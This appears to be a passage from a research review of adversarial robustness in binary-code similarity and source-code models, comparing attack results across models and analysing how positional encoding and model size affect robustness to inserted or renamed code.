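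They ran both attacks on 100 compiled functions. The table shows how often at least one version of the target reached the top five in a collection of 128:

| Model | Before editing | Earlier attack | Explainer-guided attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| jTrans | 49% | 82% | 91% |
| SAFE | 41% | 78% | 81% |
| GMN | 65% | 70% | 79% |
| Gemini | 53% | 63% | 67% |

The first column shows that GMN returned a target version in 65% of cases even before the attack, so the new attack added only 14 percentage points, compared with 42 for jTrans. On SAFE, the new attack succeeded on only three more functions out of 100 than the earlier attack. Bringing all four versions into the top five remained difficult, with success rates from zero for jTrans to 15% for SAFE.

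Chen and colleagues then tried to disguise functions affected by five real OpenSSL vulnerabilities. Their attack raised jTrans's average similarity between these functions and harmless targets from 0.869 to 0.917. The average function in the collection scored 0.876, so the edited functions became more similar to the target than most, but this alone doesn't show they would appear among the top results.

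### Why models fail on different edits

Uhm and colleagues, whose binary edits the first section described, made the most varied comparison. They applied eight kinds of edit to 620 programs, producing 9,565 variants, and tested six models. The table shows recall, the share of true matches that a model recognises, before and after two groups of edits. The first group makes small changes, such as substituting or reordering instructions and swapping registers. The second moves whole blocks of code elsewhere in the file.

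| Model | Main source of information | Recall, small changes | Recall, moved blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genius | Control-flow graph | 94.3% → 56.4% | 95.2% → 90.7% |
| Gemini | Control-flow graph | 88.6% → 55.4% | 90.5% → 85.7% |
| Asm2Vec | Sampled paths through the code | 81.9% → 73.3% | 69.8% → 68.7% |
| SAFE | Sequence of instructions | 78.2% → 50.9% | 76.2% → 69.5% |
| Trex | Instructions, with training on execution traces | 90.5% → 83.1% | 89.7% → 86.1% |
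| BinShot | Sequence of instructions | 95.3% → 27.1% | 97.2% → 3.6% |

BinShot was the best model on unedited code and by far the worst after either group of edits. It receives the instructions in file order and gets no separate information about how the blocks connect. Trex is also a BERT-type transformer, with almost the same input limit, but it lost few matches. Uhm and colleagues suggest that Trex gained from pretraining on traces, which record what code does as it runs, but they did not test this by training Trex without traces.

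Preprocessing matters too, because each tool simplifies the code before the network receives it. SAFE, for example, replaces memory addresses and large numbers with placeholders. Changing one large number to another therefore doesn't affect the network's input, but replacing one type of instruction with another does.

The ranking changes again when an obfuscation tool rewrites a program's control flow. Control-flow flattening, which routes every step through one central switch, cut Genius's recall by 67 percentage points and Gemini's by 61. Asm2Vec lost 19 points, and BinShot was also relatively robust. Flattening changes the structure of the control-flow graph, which both Genius and Gemini work from. Each node in this graph is a straight run of instructions, and each arrow is a possible jump.

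Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving ML-based Binary Function Similarity Detection*, examined this dependence in 11 systems. They made 1,000 damaged copies of each of 5,000 functions by deleting instructions at random, then fitted simple models to estimate which features drove the similarity scores. In all eight systems that use the graph, a feature of the graph mattered most. In Gemini, for example, the overall similarity of the graphs had an importance of 0.381, compared with 0.109 for the most important type of instruction. In SAFE, Trex and jTrans, which they classed as not using the graph, a type of instruction mattered most.

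They then changed the graphs without changing what the functions do, so that unrelated functions had identical graphs and matching functions had different ones. Most of the 11 systems made mistakes. Adding such examples to the training data made the systems up to 12.7% better at ranking the right function first. Part of the weakness therefore came from training sets that rarely included different functions with the same graph.

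A graph can still help against an attacker who cannot change it freely. *Adversarial Attacks against Binary Similarity Systems* (2023) reports peak targeted success rates of 60.68% against SAFE, 59.68% against GMN and 27.54% against Gemini. Attacks on the two graph models, GMN and Gemini, took more effort when the two functions being compared had graphs of very different sizes. Uhm and colleagues found a similar pattern when they added instructions that cancel one another out. Genius and Gemini still performed well when these instructions stayed inside one block, but performed worse when added junk code came with a jump and a new block.

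Copying only the target function's graph is rarely enough to force a match. When Sauger and colleagues imitated only the target's branches, every classifier except GGSNN still rated the edited function as more similar to its original than to the target. The attack succeeded against the others only when it also imitated the target's instructions.

Another remedy is to describe the code in a more stable way. *ORCAS* (2025) uses dominance relations. One block dominates another if every route to the second passes through the first. In about 1,800 obfuscated functions, these relations were more stable than the ordinary graph. This too is a change of representation that a developer could make without enlarging the network.

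### Input limits

Four of the six models that Uhm and colleagues tested limit how much code they accept. BinShot and Trex take at most about 250 tokens, Asm2Vec takes 500 instructions from its sampled paths, and SAFE takes 512. Genius and Gemini have no such limit.

If an attacker adds 15 instructions to the start of a function that exactly fills BinShot's input, at one token per instruction, the last 15 instructions, or 6% of the function, no longer fit. If Trex needs three tokens per instruction, it can hold only about 83 instructions, and the same addition pushes out about 18% of them. In a function well below the limit, the addition pushes out nothing.

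Large additions could do much more damage this way. The functions that Capozzi and colleagues attacked averaged about 100 instructions, and their fully successful untargeted attacks on Trex added about 200. If their version of Trex had the same limit, it may have failed in some cases because part of the original function no longer fitted. In a separate test on Gemini, SAFE and jTrans, they penalised large additions. As the average number of added instructions fell from 206 to 20, untargeted success fell from 96% to 25%.

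Attacks can also work without truncation. Uhm and colleagues forced false matches in BinShot by adding code that never runs to the start of a function. They chose each instruction by testing which candidate most increased the similarity to the target function. Successful attacks added 14.75 instructions on average. With at most 20 added instructions, the attack succeeded about 79% of the time across ten target functions. With at most 100, it succeeded at least 98.9% of the time for every target and 100% for one. Adding 15 instructions leaves at least 94% of BinShot's input for the original code, so truncation cannot explain most of these false matches.

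That near-perfect rate applies only to BinShot. The other five models faced the additions designed for BinShot, and their average accuracy ranged from 86% for Trex to 97% for Genius. Direct attacks on those models might have been much more successful.

A longer input does not guarantee robustness either. Uhm, Kwon and Koo (2025), in *On the Learnability, Robustness, and Adaptability of Deep Learning Models*, built two versions of BinShot that accept 512 tokens and trained each on code from a different obfuscation tool. One version recognised 86.6% of the matches after control-flow flattening by the tool whose code it had trained on, but only 21.2% after flattening by the other tool. The second tool's programs also came from a different compiler, which may account for part of the drop. The new versions differed from the original in encoder, tokeniser and training data as well as input length,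 so the experiment can't isolate the effect of input length.

### Accuracy does not guarantee robustness

Capozzi and colleagues found that the models that were most accurate on unedited code were not the most robust. Under the untargeted attack, the recall of GMN, SAFE and Trex fell from 94–95% to 2–4%. Gemini's recall fell from 71% to 7%, and Zeek's from 73% to 5%.

This supports the modest conclusion that accuracy on ordinary code does not predict performance under attack. 7% is hardly more useful than 2%, so the result is not a good reason to choose Gemini for its robustness. Models are hard to rank when an attack nearly always works. A weaker attack, or one with a strict limit on added instructions, would distinguish them better.

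Catalog1, a much simpler tool with no neural network, compares functions by fingerprints of short groups of bytes. Its recall fell from 69% to 60% under the same attack, so it missed more matches than most of the neural models on ordinary code but found far more than they did on attacked code. Capozzi and colleagues think this may be because their edits are a poor way to change its fingerprints. Targeted attacks on Catalog1 succeeded 43% of the time, close to the rate for jTrans.

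*Is Function Similarity Over-Engineered?* introduces a simple neural model that receives only a function's raw bytes and matches the accuracy of the best systems in several settings. Measuring the model's robustness would require attacking it.

### No evidence of a size trend

These experiments show no trend in robustness with model size, and they could not have established one. Even with parameter counts, the main comparison contains only three transformers, and one of them, PalmTree, passes its output to a recurrent network. If robustness were unrelated to size, ranking three models by robustness would still match their ranking by size, or its reverse, a third of the time. The three models also differ in tokeniser, training task and treatment of control flow; for example, jTrans uses position embeddings that link each jump to its destination.

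jTrans and CLAP come closest to a controlled pair, since CLAP uses jTrans's architecture but has extra training that ties its embeddings to English descriptions of the source code. When Sauger and colleagues used their edited functions as search queries, 44% of the attacks on jTrans brought the target into the top ten and kept the original out, compared with 28% for CLAP. When only the first result counted, the rates were 14% for jTrans and 15% for CLAP. As with CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, training alone can make a clear difference on some measures.

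No published study appears to vary parameter count alone in a transformer for binary code. Such a study could train jTrans's design at several widths on the same functions, with the same tokeniser and input limit, and then attack each version directly on the functions that all of them match.

There also appear to be no controlled robustness tests of large language models on assembly code. Part of the difficulty is that obfuscated assembly overflows the context windows of most open models. *OASIF* (2026), a system that helps language models follow instructions about such code, addresses this by compressing the code with a separate encoder before passing it to the language model. A comparison of large and small language models on obfuscated assembly would therefore have to give them the same usable context. Otherwise, it might measure how much of the program each model received rather than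 their robustness.

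## How positional encoding affects robustness

A transformer's positional encoding, which represents where each token stands, may affect how much a useless line near the top of a function disturbs the model. In one test on source code, encoding the distances between tokens instead of their absolute positions cut the performance drop from inserted code by at least half in code completion, but made much less difference in code search. Many small, older code models use absolute positions, while most large, newer ones use a rotary encoding, so a difference in robustness between the two groups could come from size, encoding, or both.

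### How the encodings work

Attention gives every pair of tokens a score, and each token takes most of its information from the tokens with the highest scores. If **x**ᵢ is the list of numbers for token *i*, the score is

score(*i*, *j*) = *Q*(**x**ᵢ) · *K*(**x**ⱼ) / √*d*

*Q* and *K* are learned transformations, the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and *d* is the length of the lists. The formula doesn't depend on token order, so without information about position, an encoder would compute the same numbers for each token in `a - b` as in `b - a`.

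Absolute encoding adds a position vector **p**ᵢ to the token's embedding **w**ᵢ before the first layer:

score(*i*, *j*) = *Q*(**w**ᵢ + **p**ᵢ) · *K*(**w**ⱼ + **p**ⱼ) / √*d*

Moving either token can therefore change the score, even if both move together. Most models of this kind use a learned vector for each position up to the input limit. The original 2017 transformer instead computed its vectors from sine and cosine waves. *Position Information in Transformers* (2021), a survey, notes that the dot product of two such wave vectors depends only on the distance between their positions. But the model transforms the vectors with *Q* and *K* before multiplying them, so the scores don't necessarily have this property.

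Relative encoding leaves the embeddings alone and adds a learned vector for the distance between the two tokens:

score(*i*, *j*) = *Q*(**x**ᵢ) · (*K*(**x**ⱼ) + **a**ⱼ₋ᵢ) / √*d*

Some versions add a single number to the score instead. *Rethinking Addressing in Language Models via Contextualized Equivariant Positional Encoding* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes ALiBi, for example, which subtracts a penalty proportional to the distance.

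Rotary encoding, which many recent language models use, splits *Q*(**x**ᵢ) and *K*(**x**ⱼ) into pairs of numbers. It treats each pair as a point on a plane and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's position. If *R*(*α*) is a rotation by the angle *α*, and **q** and **k** are one such pair from each token, then

*R*(*iθ*)**q** · *R*(*jθ*)**k** = **q** · *R*((*j* − *i*)*θ*)**k**

The right-hand side depends only on the difference in position. Tokens at positions 5 and 7 turn by 5*θ* and 7*θ*, a difference of 2*θ*. If both move three places, they turn by 8*θ* and 10*θ*, and the difference is still 2*θ*. Each pair of numbers has its own *θ*. In a common setting, the fastest pair turns by one radian (57 degrees) per token and the slowest by about a ten-thousandth of a radian.

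### Inserting three tokens

Suppose a function has 10 tokens, and someone inserts three tokens of dead code after the fourth. Tokens 5 to 10 move to positions 8 to 13, so under absolute encoding six tokens get new position vectors. The 10 original tokens form 45 pairs:

| Original pairs | Number | Absolute encoding | Relative or rotary encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both before the insertion | 6 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
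| One on each side | 24 | Changed | Changed |
| Both after the insertion | 15 | Changed | Unchanged |

The insertion changes the positional information in 39 pairs under absolute encoding and in 24 under relative encoding. The difference is the 15 pairs that lie entirely after the insertion.

The advantage can be much greater in a long function, because some relative encodings treat all distances beyond a limit as equal. Inserting the dead code in the middle of a 400-token function changes the encoding of 59,900 of its 79,800 token pairs (75%) if positions are absolute, and 40,000 if they are relative without a limit. With a limit of 32 tokens, the insertion changes only 496 pairs (0.6%), because nearly all the pairs that span it were already at least 32 tokens apart.

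These counts cover only position, and only in the first layer. Whatever the encoding, the three new tokens also take some attention away from the original ones. Any change in one token's numbers can then spread to other tokens in later layers. Under rotary encoding, the 24 token pairs that span the insertion can change a lot, because three extra tokens rotate the fastest pair of numbers by three radians, nearly half a circle.

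A relative encoding also doesn't guarantee that a model ignores absolute position. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) reports that generative models can recover position without any encoding. One likely reason is that each token in such a model receives information only from earlier tokens, whose number depends on the token's position.

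Renaming usually disturbs positions less than inserting code does. If `result` and `color` are one token each, replacing one with the other doesn't move any other token. But if the tokeniser splits the new name into three tokens, each occurrence pushes all later tokens back by two places, so the renaming also acts as a series of small insertions.

### A test on source code

Li, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look into Transformer-Based Code Intelligence Through Code Transformation*, compared the two encodings in models that were otherwise alike. They trained transformers to complete code, to find code that matches an English query, and to summarise code in English. They then applied 27 kinds of edit to Java programs and 24 to Python programs. For each kind of edit, they scored the models only on the programs it could change.

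Most of the edits preserve behaviour, but one deletes `print` statements, and another can turn a whole-number variable into a decimal one, which in Java changes the result of a division such as 7/2. The edits were also fixed in advance, so they were not an adversarial attack.

The table shows relative drops in score for the two most damaging groups of edits, which are renaming and insertions or deletions. The score is mean reciprocal rank for completion and search. For summaries, it is BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text.

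| Task | Insertions and deletions, absolute | Insertions and deletions, relative | Renaming, absolute | Renaming, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completion, Java | 10.62% | 5.37% | 9.54% | 9.81% |
| Completion, Python | 12.45% | 3.65% | 8.73% | 8.46% |
| Search, Java | 26.77% | 24.71% | 42.21% | 41.59% |
| Search, Python | 23.34% | 23.82% | 38.22% | 37.88% |
| Summaries, Java | 5.31% | 5.03% | 8.02% | 6.13% |
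| Summaries, Python | 5.21% | 3.81% | 4.83% | 3.57% |

Li and colleagues conclude that relative encoding makes these models more robust to most edits, but the size of the benefit varies widely. It is large for insertions in code completion, where the model predicts the next token and depends heavily on the tokens just before it. In code search it is small in Java and slightly negative in Python. Relative encoding made almost no difference to robustness against renaming in completion and search, as expected, since renaming moves few tokens. In summarisation, however, it helped against renaming at least as much as against insertions, so some of its benefit there is probably unrelated to shifted positions.

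Another of their experiments, which inserted junk code at the front, in the middle or at the end of each program, is a sharper test of how much the shift matters. Junk at the front changes the absolute position of every original token but not the distances between them. If the shift caused most of the damage, relative encoding should have prevented most of it. In Python code search, junk at the front cut the score by 88% with absolute encoding and 86% with relative encoding. The Java figures were 43% and 42%. Most of the harm in search must therefore have come from something else, such as the content of the junk or how much of the program still fit into the input.

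They also trained models on syntax trees, which show how the parts of a program fit together. A parser builds the tree, and a fixed procedure turns it back into a sequence for the transformer. With this input, the choice of encoding hardly mattered. Averaged over all the edits, Java completion performance fell by 2.61% with absolute encoding and 2.60% with relative encoding. In completion, the tree alone had reduced the drop from insertions from 10.62% to 3.31%, which left little for a better encoding to improve. That can't explain the result for Python code search, where insertions still reduced the tree-based models' performance by 23% with absolute encoding and 24% with relative encoding.

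This design gives better evidence about encoding than a comparison of published models would, because the training data and the rest of the network stayed the same. However, the models, from 2022, are very small by current standards. They had six layers and a width of 512, which in a standard transformer means about 20 million parameters, not counting the token embeddings. Li and colleagues trained them from scratch on 165,000 Java or 252,000 Python functions and tested neither pretrained models nor rotary encoding. A much larger model with far more training might respond differently to a change in encoding.

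### Shifted positions in larger models

*The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* (Sinha, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2022) tested whether pretraining on a lot of English text teaches models with absolute positions that only the distances between tokens matter. The tests kept each sentence the same but numbered its tokens from, say, 101 instead of 1. This changes every position vector but preserves every distance. Inserting code at the front of a program shifts the existing tokens in much the same way, but it also adds new tokens that take some of the model's attention.

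Even a small shift in a prompt's starting position can change a model's output. A medium-sized GPT-2 continued "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but it continued with "the" when the same words started at position 10.

In a larger test, models had to give a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in each of 67,000 pairs. Shifting the positions sharply lowered the accuracy of GPT-2, BART and Meta's OPT models but not RoBERTa, even though Sinha and colleagues had made the test easier by leaving the start token in its usual place and adding a separator before the sentence, both of which improved the results.

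Sinha and colleagues then gave six language tasks to OPT models with 125 million to 30 billion parameters. Shifting the positions usually lowered accuracy, but less so when the prompt included five solved examples. They report that larger models were affected more. They suggest that a model has to be trained on words in many positions before it learns that only the distance between them matters, and that a model with more parameters may need more data to learn this.

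The evidence that larger models were no more robust to position shifts is stronger than the evidence that they were less robust. Five of the six tasks have only two possible answers, so a small model that starts just above 50% accuracy can lose much less than a large model. The effect of shifting was also erratic, with some prompts working best at a shifted position. On one task, the 30-billion-parameter model was most accurate with a shift of 300.

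RoBERTa's result matters for code because CodeBERT shares its architecture, including learned absolute positions. *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?* (2020) offers a possible reason for the difference between RoBERTa and GPT-2. It used a linear formula to predict each position from its vector, and the predictions were off by an average of 1 place for GPT-2, 6 for RoBERTa and 34 for BERT. Models whose vectors identify positions less exactly may be less affected when those positions shift. CodeBERT could therefore be fairly tolerant of shifted positions despite its absolute encoding, though pretraining on code may have changed that.

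Fine-tuning can make a model depend on position. When Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned models on text starting at one position and tested them on text starting at another, scores fell. A code model fine-tuned only on functions that begin at the first position could develop the same dependence. Varying the starting position during training would be an easy remedy to try, and Sinha and colleagues cite a 2021 translation system that handled unfamiliar lengths better after this kind of training.

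The study's method doesn't work on relative encodings, because adding the same amount to every position leaves the distances between them unchanged. The study therefore shows a weakness of absolute encoding but doesn't measure how much robustness relative encoding would add.

### What theory predicts about position

He and Xing (2026), in *Impact of Positional Encoding*, derive a bound on the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error on new data and its error on the training data. Their transformer has one layer and one attention head. Each prompt contains several examples of a hidden linear rule, and the model has to apply the rule to a new input. If each input has *d* numbers and the model trains on *m* prompts, a trainable positional encoding adds about

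*C*√*d* / √*m*

to the bound, where *C* limits how far the encoding can change the rule that the model effectively applies. Under an attack that moves the inputs by up to *ε*, the added part becomes

*C*(√*d* + *ε*) / √*m*

multiplied by a factor that applies to the whole bound under attack. With *d* = 5, an attack of strength 0.02 makes the part in brackets less than 1% larger, and one of strength 0.3 makes it 13% larger.

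He and Xing conclude that a trainable encoding makes a transformer more vulnerable. Their bound alone can't establish this, because they derive it by adding a term to the bound for a model without positional encoding, so it would be higher even if the encoding did no harm. Their simulations are better evidence. At every prompt length, the model with a trainable encoding had a larger gap than the model without one, both with and without an attack. Rotary encoding, which has no trained parameters, gave about the same gap as no encoding.

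Even so, the simulations are weak evidence about code. The order of the examples makes no difference to a linear rule, so a positional encoding can only hinder the model in this task, whereas a model of code would lose much of a program's meaning without positional information. The simulations also multiplied the encoding's starting values by 25, to bring them to about the same scale as the rest of the input.

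When position carries information, an encoding can make a model more robust. In *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers*, Mannes (2026) trained image models of about 22 million parameters with learned absolute, wave-based or rotary encodings, or with none. After heavy image compression, the models without an encoding lost a much larger share of their accuracy than the others. The three encodings gave similar results, with rotary slightly ahead. The comparison of encodings is fair because the models were all about the same size. But compression damages the content of an image without moving anything, so we can infer little from these results about inserted code.

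A second theoretical argument links rotary encoding to depth, and so indirectly to size. Liu (2026), in *Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation*, considers the slowest-turning pair of numbers, which carries information about long distances. Over an input of *L* tokens, it turns by *L*/*b* radians, where *b* is a constant called the base. Liu takes the cosine of this angle as the similarity that one layer preserves. If the losses in *N* layers are roughly independent, the similarity left at the end is

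cos(*L*/*b*)^*N*

A small loss in each layer can therefore become a large one in a deep model. With a base of 10,000 and 4,096 tokens, one layer preserves 92% of the similarity and 32 layers preserve about 6%. LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters has these settings and works at that length. Liu describes such models as marginal but operational and argues that their weakness appears mainly on tasks that depend on distant parts of a text.

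The formula assumes that losses multiply from layer to layer. But a rotary model applies the same rotation separately in each layer, to the numbers it uses for scoring, so the rotations don't simply accumulate. The prediction also concerns long inputs. For a function of 400 tokens, the formula leaves 97% of the similarity after 32 layers. Developers can compensate for greater depth by raising the base, which only has to grow with about the square root of the number of layers. LLaMA 3 8B uses a base of 500,000. The analysis gives a reason to test deep code models on whole files or repositories, but almost no reason to expect a deeper model to be more fragile when someone adds a line to a short function.

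### Jump targets in binary code

In compiled code, the next instruction to run may be far away in the file, because a jump can send the program anywhere in the function. Ordinary positional encodings represent only the order in the file. *jTrans* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2022) changes the encoding of a BERT-type model to include jumps. If a jump leads to the token at position 14, the model replaces the jump's address with a special token, `JUMP_14`, whose embedding is the same vector that marks position 14. The jump and its target therefore share part of their input, and Wang and colleagues prove that, on average, the jump gives its target a higher attention score than it gives other tokens. The method covers only jumps with a fixed destination.

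If inserting three tokens pushes the jump's target to position 17, jTrans changes the jump token to `JUMP_17`, so the jump is still linked to its target. But the token's embedding also changes, even if the jump comes before the insertion and hasn't moved. A model that used one general token for all jumps would have kept the same embedding. The shared vectors could therefore make jTrans more robust to some edits and less robust to others. In the attacks by Capozzi and colleagues, hiding a match from jTrans was about as easy as hiding one from the other models.

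jTrans ranked the right function first among 10,000 candidates 62.5% of the time, compared with 32.0% for the best earlier system. In *On the Effectiveness of Custom Transformers for Binary Analysis* (RAID 2025), Li, Gao and colleagues attribute much of this advantage in ordinary accuracy to fine-tuning, the final stage of training. They trained jTrans, plain BERT and three other custom designs on the same programs and fine-tuned them all in the same way. No custom design was then significantly better than BERT at finding matching functions, and BERT generally matched or beat the custom designs across four tasks.

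The same study trained BERT and jTrans at three sizes each, so it varies both parameter count and the treatment of position. The table shows F1 scores for two tasks, recovering the types of variables and predicting function names:

| Parameters | Types, BERT | Types, jTrans | Names, BERT | Names, jTrans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 87 million | 0.904 | 0.908 | 0.554 | 0.567 |
| 156 million | 0.936 | 0.913 | 0.619 | 0.588 |
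| About 307 million | 0.893 | 0.338 | 0.619 | 0.582 |

jTrans was slightly ahead at the smallest size and behind at the two larger ones. That might mean that the special encoding helps small models and hinders large ones. But the score of 0.338 looks more like a failed training run than a gradual effect of size, since the same large model did reasonably well at predicting names. Li and colleagues repeated their tests on different samples of the test data, which doesn't show how much the results would vary if they trained each model again.

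None of these scores measures robustness. The training and test programs included some obfuscated code, but nobody searched for edits that would make a particular model fail, and the scores don't compare each function before and after an edit. Attacking the six trained models directly would be a natural next step, but it wouldn't test rotary encoding, because both designs use learned absolute positions.

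### Size and encoding change together

The usual encoding in general language models has changed from learned absolute positions to rotary encoding, as a list compiled by Sinha and colleagues shows. BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, which they date to 2019, and GPT-3 (2020) use learned absolute positions. GPT-J (2021), GPT-NeoX (2022) and PaLM (2022) use rotary encoding. Code models inherited these choices. CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT use learned absolute positions, following RoBERTa, while CodeGen, Code Llama and Qwen2.5-Coder use rotary encoding and are mostly far larger.

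Suppose a small model with absolute positions loses 12% of its accuracy after an insertion, and a large rotary model loses 6%. These two results can't show whether encoding or size explains the difference. That requires also testing a large model with absolute positions and a small rotary one. If the large absolute model loses 12% and the small rotary one loses 6%, encoding explains the whole difference. If the losses are reversed, size explains it.

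Positional encoding could easily affect robustness enough to matter. In the Python completion test, changing only the encoding reduced the relative drop caused by insertions from 12.45% to 3.65%. In CodeCrash, when useless code was added, the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.1 model lost 10.5% of its accuracy and the 405-billion-parameter model lost 8.0%. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but the figures suggest that encoding might matter as much as a fiftyfold increase in size.

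Differences in positional encoding can make large models look either more or less robust than they are. In the authorship experiment by Dipongkor and colleagues, the small encoders with absolute positions were more robust than the larger DeepSeek-Coder and Code Llama, which use rotary encoding. If rotary encoding helps against the edits tested, the larger models would have been even further behind had all the models used the same encoding. If it hurts, it might explain part of their disadvantage.

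StarCoder, whose standard version has about 15 billion parameters, uses learned absolute positions instead of rotary encoding. In Li and Tang's test with useless code, it made fewer mistakes in most comparisons than StarCoder2 and Code Llama, which were smaller and use rotary encoding. The test was poorly controlled, but its results do not support the idea that absolute positions make a large model fragile.

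Comparisons within one model family mostly avoid confusing the effect of size with that of positional encoding. The Pythia, Qwen2.5, LLaMA 3.1 and CodeGen models use rotary encoding at every size, so a change of encoding type can't explain the trends in those families. The risk is greatest when comparing CodeBERT-sized encoders with recent generative models, because the two groups also differ in training data and training task.

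Separating the effects of model size and positional encoding would take at least four code models, a small and a large one for each encoding, all trained on the same data with the same tokeniser and input limit. The choice of encoding would barely change the parameter count, since position vectors account for about 0.4 million of the 125 million parameters in a model like CodeBERT. Researchers could then attack each model directly by renaming identifiers and by inserting dead code at the front, in the middle and at the end. Training each model several times would show whether any difference was larger than the normal variation between training runs.
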